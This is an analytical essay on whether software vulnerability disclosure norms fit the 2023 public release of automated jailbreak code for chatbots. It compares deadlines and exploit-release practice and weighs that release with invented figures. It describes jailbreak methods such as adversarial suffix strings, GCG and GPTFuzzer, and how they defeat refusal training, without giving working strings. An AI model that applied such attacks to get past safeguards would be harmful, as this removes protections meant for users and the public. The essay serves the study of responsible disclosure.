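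According to Schneier, a deadline works because the threat of publication puts almost as much pressure on a maker as publication itself, and it gives the maker a head start. But the threat has to be real, so he thinks coordinated disclosure is a good idea only as long as researchers are prepared to publish everything.

CERT/CC describes the process in some detail, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Report. A researcher sends a description of the flaw to the maker or, if she wants help, to CERT/CC.
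2. Confirmation. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline because the flaw is minor or because it is short of staff. If it accepts, it contacts the maker.
3. Deadline. CERT/CC sets a publication date, typically 45 days after it first tried to reach the maker.
4. Fix. The maker writes and tests a patch. Other companies may have built the faulty component into their own products, and they get a warning and, if possible, the patch before the public does.
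5. Draft. One or two weeks before the date, the maker and the researcher comment on a draft of the announcement. The flaw also gets a CVE number, a public label that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.
6. Publication. CERT/CC, the maker and often the researcher announce the flaw and explain how to get the patch.

If the maker never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder, warns the other companies it can find, and publishes anyway. Researchers wait by custom, and nobody can force them to. CERT/CC says that a researcher owns the information and may publish it whenever she likes.

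Publication protects no one until users install the patch, so CERT/CC counts deployment as a separate phase. The process also assumes a maker who can write a patch, and language models may not have one.

The details may go to many people before publication. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to tell anyone it trusts who can help with a solution, including outside experts, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Schneier disliked such arrangements because they create insiders who know about dangers that everyone else is exposed to. But they also give researchers options between telling one company and telling the public.

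### The deadlines, and why they are shrinking

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has had the most influential deadline of recent years, and has changed it often. At first, it gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. After it exposed flaws in Apple's and Microsoft's products when those companies missed the deadline, it added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch scheduled, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even if the maker fixed the flaw much sooner, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

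From 2021, Project Zero followed a "90 + 30" rule. A maker had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 83 and details published on day 113. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also publicly name the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after each report, without describing the flaw.

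On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) ended Project Zero's grace period and the extra month for users. Project Zero now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been patched. It will cut that deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut for the flaws that Anthropic reports to other companies.

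Other guidelines allow more time or set no deadline. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days but no extensions. The international standard, ISO/IEC 29147 (2018), advises makers on how to receive reports and announce fixes, and leaves the timing to them and the researchers. In October 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project to revise the standard.

| Rule | Days from report to publication | If attackers already use the flaw | Other exceptions |
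|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Probably sooner | Later if the fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system |
| Project Zero | 90 now, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7, under a wider Google policy | Sooner if the maker asks or the details are already public; later for a few hardware flaws |
| Anthropic | 90 now; from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 | Later for software that is hard to update and for changes to a standard |
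| VulnCheck | 120 | 7 | No extensions |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | None set | None set | None set |

Even the seven-day rules for emergencies allow more time than the few days OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to have had in July 2023.

CERT/CC's deadline was once the tough one. It has stayed at 45 days since 2000, and CERT/CC still says that this is hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter one "won't realistically help". (It has lost some of its central place, however. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stopped using the reporting platform that CERT/CC had developed and moved to one that it manages itself, as Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reported.)

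Project Zero and Anthropic both say they changed their policies because of AI. Keeping a flaw secret helps only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Anthropic says that the old policies assumed nobody would, but that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it is seeing more of these rediscoveries. In an invented example, if an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw each month, the flaw stays secret for 90 days about 86% of the time. If the chance is 30% a month, it stays secret for 90 days only 34% of the time, and cutting the wait to 30 days raises that to 70%.

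Neither organisation has published the real rate. Project Zero's best evidence is its own work. Silvanovich writes that the team now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. If Google's researchers have sped up this much, attackers with similar models probably have too. In 1999 Rauch had only anecdotes to support his claim that someone else usually already knows about a flaw, but AI is making that claim more accurate.

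The vendors Project Zero consulted raised sensible objections to shortening the disclosure period suddenly. They said that it would expose flaws they had not had time to fix, that they would neglect worse flaws that had no deadline, and that a company with no hope of meeting a deadline might not even try. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the period in stages.

Anthropic has had trouble following its own rule. When it announced the new deadlines, it had not yet published serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier and that were already due for publication, and it gave the software's makers another 30 days. AI can find flaws faster than maintainers can handle them, and it is awkward to publish a flaw when the maintainer is an overwhelmed volunteer.

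Anthropic gives makers less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero doesn't vary its deadline by severity. Project Zero argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with a flaw but not how likely the attacker is to find it. That is true, but the expected harm depends on both, so Anthropic's distinction seems reasonable as long as makers can't fix everything at once.

### Exploit code is a separate question

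CERT/CC advises researchers to decide how much to publish separately from the deadline. They can release everything, including a proof of concept, or only a short description and a remedy. CERT/CC does not tell them which to choose, but it says the announcement needs enough detail to get people to act, because that is the purpose of disclosure.

Supporters of releasing exploits say that people often won't act on anything less. Schneier argued that a maker can call a vague report false and a detailed report without code theoretical. His recent example was the researcher Niels Ferguson, who had found a flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but withheld the details because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and customers had no way to tell who was right. *Anti hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, a column by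 the people who wrote the security book *Hacking Exposed*, reported that readers had used their material to get managers to take security seriously.

Exploits are also useful for testing. An administrator can run one against her own network to find out which machines are vulnerable. According to Schneier, demonstration code is the only way to verify that a vendor's patch fixes the vulnerability. The same reasoning supports releasing the 2023 attack code.

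Schneier's essay also contains the main argument against publishing exploits. He asks the reader to imagine a graph of a flaw's danger over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw and falls when the maker releases a patch, though never to zero, because many people don't install it. He calls the area under the line the window of exposure, and the aim of any disclosure policy is to make it as small as possible. The danger rises most steeply when someone writes an exploit, "by orders of magnitude" in Schneier's view, because software can "separate skill from ability". Anyone can then copy the tool for free and use it.

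His picture allows a rough calculation, though he doesn't make one. Suppose that a few criminals know of a flaw, that the danger is 1 unit a month, and that under secrecy the maker takes 24 months to fix it. The total is 24. If publishing a description triples the danger but gets the flaw fixed in four months, the total falls to 12. If the researcher also publishes an exploit and the danger rises to 20 units a month, the total over the same four months is 80, which is far worse than secrecy. The exploit would have to get the flaw fixed within about five weeks to do better than secrecy, and in less than three to do better than the description alone.

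These figures are made up, but they show what the disagreement is about. Someone who favours publishing the exploit has to believe either that makers react much faster to code than to a description, or that attackers would soon have had their own exploit. Zou and colleagues relied on the second belief.

Schneier tried to distinguish demonstration code, which he approved of, from polished tools for people with no skill, but he admitted that the distinction was not clear-cut. People had vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, a program that scans a network for weaknesses, and a few years later companies were selling programs of the same kind. The password cracker that hackers had used to embarrass Microsoft was also sold as a tool for administrators. Schneier wrote that the difference was sometimes "merely marketing" and that, when in doubt, he would release the tool.

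He also advised readers to consider who is publishing. Companies often announce flaws to promote their own products, and he was tired of it, but he conceded that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. Both points apply fairly well to Gray Swan's release of nanoGCG.

### Waiting, trimming and Metasploit

The most common compromise is to delay publishing the exploit. Under its 2025 trial, Project Zero named the affected product within a week but withheld technical details and proof-of-concept code until the deadline, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*. Anthropic waits 45 days after a patch is available before it shares full technical details, and is cutting the wait to 30 days.

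Waiting for the patch makes sense because some of the reasons for releasing an exploit disappear once the maker has fixed the flaw. Nobody then needs to prove that the flaw exists or press the maker to act. The exploit is still useful for testing and research, but those can usually wait a few weeks while people install the patch.

Another compromise is to trim the exploit so that it demonstrates the flaw without doing damage, or so that it runs only for people who can repair it. Some exploits on Bugtraq had been crippled in this way, while others were badly written, according to *Microsoft's responsible vulnerability disclosure the new non issue*. Trimming stops the least skilled attackers from using the exploit, but an expert can often restore what is missing. The antisec manifesto mocks such changes as "silly edits".

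A researcher can withhold so much detail that a disclosure is no longer useful. At the Black Hat security conference in 2006, Dave Maynor and Jon Ellch showed a video in which they took control of an Apple laptop in less than a minute, but they gave no details that would have let anyone repeat the attack. Schneier (2006), in *Faux Disclosure*, recommended an essay that described this as disclosing a flaw "without really disclosing it". A video like that can frighten the public, but administrators can't use it to test their systems and other researchers can't verify the attack.

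Culp proposed publishing a checker instead of an exploit. The checker would tell an administrator whether her system has the flaw without breaking into it, and ideally would work only for someone who already controls the system. If nobody could build a tool that limited, he thought it better to build none.

In practice the profession has accepted tools that go much further than Culp or even Schneier wanted. The usual example is Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits that the researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003 and that the security company Rapid7 now owns. The exploits share a common format, so a user can choose one and aim it at a target without writing or even understanding it. Professional testers use Metasploit to attack their clients' systems with permission, and criminals can download it too.

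By Schneier's 2001 standard, Metasploit looks very much like an easy-to-use exploit kit. Its supporters usually argue that defenders need to test their systems with the tools attackers have. They add that most of the exploits target flaws that already have a patch, so an administrator who finds one that works against her network knows how to fix it. People who compare the 2023 attack code with Metasploit are appealing to this custom of publishing exploits, which depends heavily on a patch being available.

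### Do published exploits cause attacks?

Culp's worms are the best evidence in the old debate that publication does harm. Their techniques might have matched published exploits by coincidence, but some of the code and file names were also identical, so at least some of the worm writers must have used what researchers had published. Without publication, a programmer able to write a worm might still have written the exploit, only later. Culp also started from five worms and traced them back to published exploits. He did not count the published exploits that led to no worm, and nobody can say how risky it is to publish one without that number.

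Rauch offered a counterexample from 1999, when someone published a flaw in Microsoft's web server program, IIS, together with an exploit. Millions of machines were vulnerable, but by his account attackers hit relatively few of them and patches came quickly. This is a single example without figures, and Rauch's company ran Bugtraq. In 2001, Code Red spread through another flaw in IIS.

He makes a similar claim about the long run. He wrote that public discussion of buffer overruns had taught programmers so much that new exploits of this type had fallen from about ten a week to a trickle. He doesn't say how he counted, or separate the effect of the discussion from other changes in how people wrote software. Schneier was still using the same bug as his example of a plain programming mistake in 2001.

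Even if flaws with a public exploit suffered ten times as many attacks as flaws without one, that would not show how much of the difference publication caused. Researchers tend to write exploits for flaws in popular programs that give an attacker a lot of control, and criminals like those flaws for the same reasons, so much of the difference might have existed without publication. Publication also makes attacks easier to notice, because defenders then know what to look for. Rauch made the related point that it is very hard to tell which unpublished flaws criminals are already using. A convincing study would have to compare flaws that were equally attractive to attackers and track attacks from before publication until well after the patch.

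An expert can see which lines of a program a patch changes, work out the flaw, and write an exploit. This used to take long enough for many people to install the patch first. Silvanovich now says that language models have shortened the time between patch and exploit so much that zero is "a reasonable, though imperfect" estimate of it. She gives no measurements, but her team has acted on this judgement by dropping the extra 30 days that users used to have. VulnCheck already treats any published patch as a public disclosure.

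The change can leave users with very little time. If a maker releases a patch on day 83, Project Zero now publishes the details seven days later instead of 30. Under the 30-day rule, a patch on day 28 will give them two days. (A maker who is quick does better than before. With a patch on day 47, the details used to come out on day 77 and now come out on day 90.)

If attackers can get an exploit from the patch within hours, withholding the proof of concept afterwards mainly inconveniences honest people. Anthropic evidently thinks withholding is still useful, since it will hold back technical details for 30 days after a patch. The organisations may disagree because they have different attackers in mind. A capable group with a good model doesn't need a published write-up, but having to work out the flaw may still slow down a less capable group, even with a model's help.

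Either way, withholding details now gains less time than it used to, and more depends on how quickly users are protected after a flaw becomes known. Silvanovich wants software makers to get patches installed faster and to prepare other measures for when no patch is ready, such as temporarily disabling the flawed part of the program.

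## Do those norms fit a flaw that has no patch?

Zou and colleagues warned the main companies, but they broke the norms of software security by giving far too little notice and by releasing attack code for a flaw that nobody had fixed. How much this counts against them depends on whether those norms make sense when nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

### The release against the norms

| Norm | Usual practice for software in 2023 | What the team did |
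|---|---|---|
| Private notice | Tell the makers of all affected products | Told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but mentioned no notice to the makers of other models that the strings broke |
| Time to fix | 45 days (CERT/CC) or 90 days (Project Zero) | Allowed a few days |
| A fix at publication | Publish with a patch where possible, or else suggest a workaround | Published with no patch, though companies could block the known strings |
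| Restraint with exploit code | Often hold it back until users can install the patch | Released the code with the paper and held back most of the strings |

The team came closest to the norm on private notice. Zou and colleagues write, under the heading "Responsible Disclosure", that they shared "preliminary results" with the four companies, so the companies may not have seen everything that was about to be published. CERT/CC shows makers a draft of its announcement one or two weeks before publication. That step alone gives makers more notice than these companies seem to have had in total.

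The team fell furthest short of disclosure norms on timing. It waited three days before publishing, compared with CERT/CC's 45, and didn't claim that attackers were already using the flaw, which is the usual reason for a shorter wait.

The companies could block the printed strings, but that did not fix the flaw as a patch would. Releasing working attack code for an unpatched web browser on three days' notice would come close to full disclosure, a practice most researchers have given up.

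### Would more time have helped?

Software researchers wait to publish a flaw because they expect a patch. If no patch is coming, waiting mostly gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves.

No patch was in sight in July 2023. Metz reported in The New York Times that experts had tried and failed for nearly a decade to prevent similar attacks on image-recognition systems. According to Zou and colleagues, hardly anyone used even the best defences for images, because they needed a lot of computing power, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow class of attacks. Their paper also cites a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that if training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. If that is right, refusal training alone can't fix a model that still contains the information needed to make a bomb.

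If the team had warned the companies on 24 July and then waited 90 days, the paper would have come out on 22 October. By that date, researchers in Maryland and Pennsylvania had in fact published the gibberish filter and the defence that uses randomly altered copies, and had tested both on the team's attack. A 90-day wait would have delayed these outsiders while the companies worked alone. The companies might not have made much progress, since Kolter could still jailbreak GPT-3.5 in December with a string much like one the team had published in July.

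Even without a patch, the companies could have used the time to try out filters, search stored conversations for similar gibberish, and warn business customers who were about to connect a chatbot to their email. If Zou and colleagues were right that jailbreaks did little harm "for the time being", it is hard to explain why the warning could not wait six weeks. The best answer is probably that businesses were quickly connecting chatbots to other systems, so each month of silence would have left more products to redesign later.

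### Why Shevlane and Dafoe distrust the comparison with software

Researchers had already argued over applying software disclosure norms to AI after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI at first held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, and it called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against their misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month.

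Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that the conditions that make disclosure work for software may not hold for AI. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such a flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. By contrast, publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped more countries build bombs but would hardly have helped anyone defend against them, because a centrifuge blueprint is no use for designing a bunker.

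Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging a publication by asking:

- whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway;
- how well each side could understand and use it;
- how many more people would work on a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists;
- whether that solution can spread cheaply to everyone who needs it.

Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher publishes. An insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while code matters most to less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. If an exploit takes almost no skill to use, even script kiddies benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want researchers to compare different forms of release, including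 sharing some tools only with other scientists.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases". Their main reason was that AI can imitate people, so misusers often exploit ordinary social habits. In one recent case, criminals had faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no one can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security, and they say that the other benefits of open science could still outweigh the harm.

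Their main reason applies better to GPT-2 than to jailbreaks. A jailbreak exploits a flaw in a product whose maker can change it, so the comparison with software is closer than it was in 2019. However, the maker has no adequate fix.

### A lock that nobody could patch

Shevlane and Dafoe also discuss a flaw in door locks that resembles the 2023 case more closely. Many offices, colleges and apartment buildings use locks that open with either an individual key or a master key for the whole building. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of codebreaking to these locks and found that anyone with one individual key and access to its lock could make the master key. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that this took little skill and left no evidence, and that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. According to Schwartz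 (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a 15-year-old made a master key using instructions and materials from a lock expert.

Blaze started with something like coordinated disclosure, quietly sending the details to people in the lock trade, law enforcement and security from the autumn of 2002. Then a draft leaked onto the internet, and in January 2003 he and AT&T decided they could no longer keep the secret and that a public warning would do more good than harm. "There's no way to warn the good guys without also alerting the bad guys," Blaze told Schwartz.

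Blaze (2003) wrote in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of the angry letters from locksmiths made two complaints, that everyone already knew about the method and that it was much too dangerous to publish. He thought these contradicted each other, but they are consistent if "everyone" means locksmiths, because most burglars could still be unaware of it. An instructor at the lock company Schlage told Schwartz that he taught the technique to his students. However, Schneier wrote in *Locks and Full Disclosure* that criminals had also known about it for over a century, and that only the customers didn't know.

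Shevlane and Dafoe think the case shows how much harder a flaw is to deal with when somebody has to replace the locks one by one. Blaze blamed the trade's secrecy. Safer designs already existed, and he thought customers could have chosen them if the trade had warned them. But in a mailing-list message, *Master Key Copying Revealed (Matt Blaze of ATT Labs)*, Sassaman (2003) wrote that the prevailing opinion in physical security was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face.

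The warning was more useful to customers choosing locks for a new building, who could act on it cheaply, than to those with hundreds of locks already installed, who could do much less. The Schlage instructor said that making keys harder to copy would add only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of each door, though builders were often told to take the cheaper route.

### Applying the framework to July 2023

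Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not defend a publication by arguing that misusers would have got the information anyway, whether because another group would soon publish the same thing or because the work adds only a little to the existing literature. They say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because everyone would publish if everyone relied on this excuse.

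This rule would exclude much of the 2023 defence, including the argument that similar techniques had already appeared in print. It would also rule out counting other academics as an alternative source of the attack, though they were the most likely one. The team could still argue that misusers were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, which is well documented, or that they might have discovered the attack themselves, for which there is little evidence.

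The rule seems right for future papers, because researchers as a group can decide whether to publish them, but too strict for past ones. No policy adopted in 2023 could have withdrawn AutoPrompt, which had been public since 2020, so a fair estimate of the harm should account for AutoPrompt's availability.

For the 2023 code, the Goldilocks zone was the people who could run research software but not write it. Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging the whole family of methods that a paper may lead to, not only the published version. The 2023 code was awkward to run, but anyone reassured by that would have failed to allow for nanoGCG, an easier version that arrived a year later.

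Large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to make a discovery on their own. Google DeepMind, for instance, already employed researchers who were looking for attacks of this kind. Universities and smaller firms were less likely to find the attack, so they gained more from its publication. The burst of research that followed is the strongest point in the release's favour under this framework.

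The release does badly on whether a fix exists. The weakness comes from how developers train language models, and no small change removes it. Companies can try to detect attacks instead, but Zou and colleagues warned that detectors for image attacks had "universally failed", because an attacker can fool the detector and the model together. Detection has worked better against the 2023 strings than it did against image attacks, but not against readable jailbreaks.

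Even a partial fix spreads unevenly. A company that runs a closed chatbot can update it for all its users at once, but everyone who has a copy of an open-weight model must replace it separately. This matters little for someone who wants to misuse his own copy, since he can remove the refusals anyway, but it matters more for a firm that uses an old copy of Llama 2 to sort its customers' messages and may never hear that it should update.

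### A worked example

Nobody has measured these factors for the 2023 release, but some invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot and that 10% of them lack a method as good as the new attack. Of those 100 people, 20% can run the code, and half of those who run it succeed. The number of extra successes is:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 10

If the researchers publish finished strings that 90% of the 100 people can use, and everything else stays the same, the number is:

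1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 45

Whether either release is worthwhile depends on how much harm each successful attack does and how much the release helps defenders. Suppose the code is worth 100 units to defenders and the strings are worth 20, because researchers can do less with them. The table shows the benefit minus the harm.

| Harm per success | Net benefit of releasing the code | Net benefit of releasing the strings |
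|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 99 | 15.5 |
| 1 unit | 90 | −25 |
| 10 units | 0 | −430 |
| 100 units | −900 | −4,480 |

Releasing the same code is good when a jailbroken chatbot can only repeat what is on the internet, but terrible when it can give real help with a weapon.

The benefit matters just as much. Suppose defenders could have got 80 of the 100 units from the paper alone, and misusers could have achieved two of the 10 successes by rebuilding the program from the paper. Then the code adds 20 units of benefit and eight successes for misusers. Releasing the code stops being worthwhile once each success does more than 2.5 units of harm, instead of 10.

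The assumption that only 10% of would-be misusers lack an equally effective method depends on how well handwritten jailbreaks work. If companies improve their safeguards until 60% lack one, and the released code still works, the same release leads to 60 extra successes per 100 would-be misusers instead of 10.

The gap between 10 and 45 also depends on nobody who runs the code sharing the results. If one person posts a working string, anyone who can paste it may benefit, and the total could rise to 45 before companies block the string. The team withheld most of its strings but released the code, so it may only have delayed some of the casual misuse.

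An average can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successes do one unit of harm each and the remaining one does 100,000. The average is about 101 units, so the expected harm from 10 successes is about 1,010 units, ten times the benefit of the code. Yet there is a 99% chance that none of the 10 is the disaster. A release with these numbers would be a bad decision but would almost always look harmless afterwards, so the lack of known misuse since 2023 can't prove that releasing the code was a good one.

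### If caution is the only remedy

The best reply for full release is that the lack of a patch is a reason to publish sooner, because there is no fix to wait for. Zou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying problem, and whether attacks like theirs should limit where people use language models. A private warning may be enough when a software maker can fix the flaw. Otherwise, the people who need to act are those deciding what to connect a language model to, and there are far too many of them to warn in confidence.

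In a December 2023 talk, Kolter compared letting a language model process text from strangers to running untrusted code, because the model handles its input somewhat as a computer handles a program. Engineers already know not to give untrusted code access to anything valuable, and they can apply the same rule to a language model without waiting for a patch.

This is a strong argument for publishing the finding. Businesses in 2023 could still choose to keep a chatbot away from private data or strangers' messages, much as Blaze's readers could choose a different lock. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that telling people to decide for themselves doesn't empower them if they have no good options, but these businesses had some.

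The argument gives much less support to publishing the code. A manager deciding whether to connect a chatbot to her customers' email needs to know roughly how often its refusals fail. She can learn this from the success rates and the recorded answers. If she suspects the researchers of exaggerating, she can ask someone to paste an attack string into ChatGPT while she watches.

In some fields, releasing code is the easiest way to prove a claim. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if an attack can break an encryption scheme within a few hours, whoever found it can send the code to anyone who wants to check it. Subtler results need formal proofs and experts to examine them. A jailbreak is even easier to check, because one string is enough to show that it works. Outsiders did need the code to confirm the success rates and that the program could keep producing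 new strings, but a few independent laboratories could have confirmed both without a public release.

A company could also run the code against its own product before deciding how far to trust the product. A successful attack would give the company good reason to be careful, but a manager who takes a failed attack as proof of safety may become less careful than before.

A supporter could add that researchers need the code to look for a fix. That argument is reasonable if there is hope of at least a partial fix, and it is compatible with the argument for caution, which rests on there being no fix yet, because people can be careful while researchers look for one. But the team could have given researchers the code privately. The experience with locks suggests that this would have worked only for a while, since Blaze's draft leaked within months after he sent it out for review.

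If caution is the remedy, an announcement should also include advice on what to be careful about. In his notice, Blaze advised building managers to give up master keys where safety mattered most, to consider designs without the flaw, or to divide a large site into several systems so that one copied key would open fewer doors. The 2023 ethics statement has no comparable advice and leaves the question of where to use language models to future research.

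Even good advice may not change much. Blaze told Schwartz that when convenience and security conflict, "convenience has a way of winning". None of the companies Metz quoted in July 2023 promised to limit what customers could connect to its chatbot.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI recently made almost the opposite choice. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and described them publicly only in vague terms, without the methods, any code or the exact dates of discovery.

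Unlike the chatbot makers of 2023, people who rely on this cryptography have something to replace it with. Nobody can patch the weaknesses, because they are in the mathematics itself. But NIST, the US standards agency, already has standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. The two companies had expected to finish moving their own systems to them in several years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Each month of secrecy gives other organisations time to move too.

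The possible harm is also far greater than from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. Secrecy protects people only as long as the secret can be guarded, which would probably be harder for a university group than for a large company.

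Secrecy has drawbacks here too. Outsiders can't check the findings, although two competitors reported them and the government took them seriously enough to issue a public warning. The joint statement also sets no date for publishing the methods, so an organisation that puts off the change doesn't face the kind of deadline Schneier thought necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which suggests that others could make them too, and they note that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

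Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts the need for care in disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a discovery and protect their systems. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, which she opposes. Cryptography became strong largely through decades of open research in which people tried to break it, she argues, and no one can assume that new discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.)

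Her distinction helps in judging the 2023 release. Someone can think Zou and colleagues were right to look for the attack and to announce it, but object to their releasing the code on the same day.

Anthropic does publish some attacks in detail. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In December, when the weaknesses were in cryptography that people depend on, the company withheld its methods.

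If researchers should withhold methods whenever a flaw affects systems in use, Zou and colleagues should have withheld theirs, because the public was already using the chatbots they attacked. If researchers should withhold methods only when a delay gives people time to protect themselves, the case for withholding the finding in 2023 was weak, since there was no fix to install and people needed the warning to be careful. The case for delaying the code was stronger, because a delay would have kept the attack from people who wanted to misuse it and could run the program but couldn't write it, for as long as nobody else released one.

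## How do researchers release jailbreak attacks now?

Researchers who attack language models still have no common rule about what to publish or whom to warn. Some withhold far more than Zou and colleagues did, while others release just as much and give similar reasons.

### A survey of 80 papers

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), Lent, Galinkin and colleagues checked whether research on the security of language models follows the norms of computer security. They searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, for "security" together with a term for a type of attack, such as "adversarial" or "backdoor". They kept the papers whose titles or abstracts showed they were relevant, which left 80 peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They estimate that the sample covers about 35% of the work on the subject at the field's main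 conferences.

In 41 of the 80 papers (51%), the researchers did not discuss ethics. None said that they had practised coordinated disclosure. There was no usable public code for 36% of the papers, because the researchers had released none, the link was broken or the online folder was empty.

Lent and colleagues criticize researchers both for not warning companies and for not releasing code, because they see warning and release as two stages of one process. They argue that the maker should hear about a flaw first, so that it can act before attackers learn of it. Once the flaw is public, missing code hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers will take the trouble to rebuild the attack, while defenders are busy with other work and may not. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers were using more than half of widely exploited software flaws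 within a day of disclosure.

That figure comes from ordinary software, where a defender who finds the flaw on her system can usually install a patch. The argument also assumes an attacker who can rebuild the attack, so it doesn't cover people who could run the code but not write it. The 2023 code helped those misusers most.

There may be innocent reasons why none of the 80 papers declared a disclosure. In many of them, researchers attacked models they had trained themselves, or old ones such as Google's BERT. Others only proposed a defence, so there may have been nothing to report. Some researchers may have warned a company without mentioning it. But Lent and colleagues found no clear statement either way even in papers on newer commercial models, such as OpenAI's.

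The survey leaves out preprints, which researchers post online without peer review, and Lent and colleagues name the 2023 paper as an example. They fear that practice is worse outside peer-reviewed venues. But Zou and colleagues discussed ethics, mentioned their warning to the companies and linked to working code, so the 2023 paper would probably have passed all three checks and done better on disclosure than every paper in the sample. The disclosure check, however, covered only whether researchers reported a warning, not how much notice they gave. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days, and Zou and colleagues gave only a few days.

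Their example of good practice is a 2024 paper by Carlini and others, who reported a flaw to OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. They admit this is hard to do for every paper. Researchers are under pressure to test as many models as possible, and each additional model may mean another company to contact personally. If nobody maintains an open-weight model, researchers may not know whom to contact.

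Lent and colleagues advise researchers to release their code when appropriate and otherwise to explain why they didn't. They add that anyone who thinks the code is too dangerous to release should also ask whether to publish the paper.

### The 2023 defence, reused

*GPTFUZZER* (September 2023), published by another group less than two months after the release, describes a program that makes new jailbreaks out of handwritten ones. Its ethics section follows the 2023 statement almost step by step. The researchers say they believe in "full transparency". They call their methods straightforward, say earlier work had alluded to them, and argue that any team with enough dedication and resources could do the same. They consider the added harm "currently minimal" because handwritten jailbreaks already work well.

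They had better evidence for that last claim than Zou and colleagues did. When they compared several methods on commercial chatbots, handwritten jailbreaks did better than GCG, which supports Zou and colleagues' view that their own attack added little. The comparison gives less support for the same claim about the new program, because it also did better than the handwritten jailbreaks.

Although they believed in full transparency, the GPTFuzzer researchers did not publish the jailbreaks it produced. They told the makers of the closed models before publication, and they offered the jailbreaks only to people with a verified educational email address. That check stops most casual misusers and is easy for academics to pass, but any student with a university account can pass it too. It also excludes people outside universities, such as an engineer at a small company who wants to test her own chatbot.

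The argument that publication adds little risk is stronger in two later papers, because the attacks they used were already public, while in 2023 only similar attacks were. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested jailbreaks that other people had published, and its researchers judged the added risk low for that reason. *Blind Compliance* (November 2026) reproduces the text of an existing jailbreak because it analyzes the wording. Its researchers reasoned that jailbreaks circulate freely among hobbyists but get little study elsewhere, so publication was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attack.

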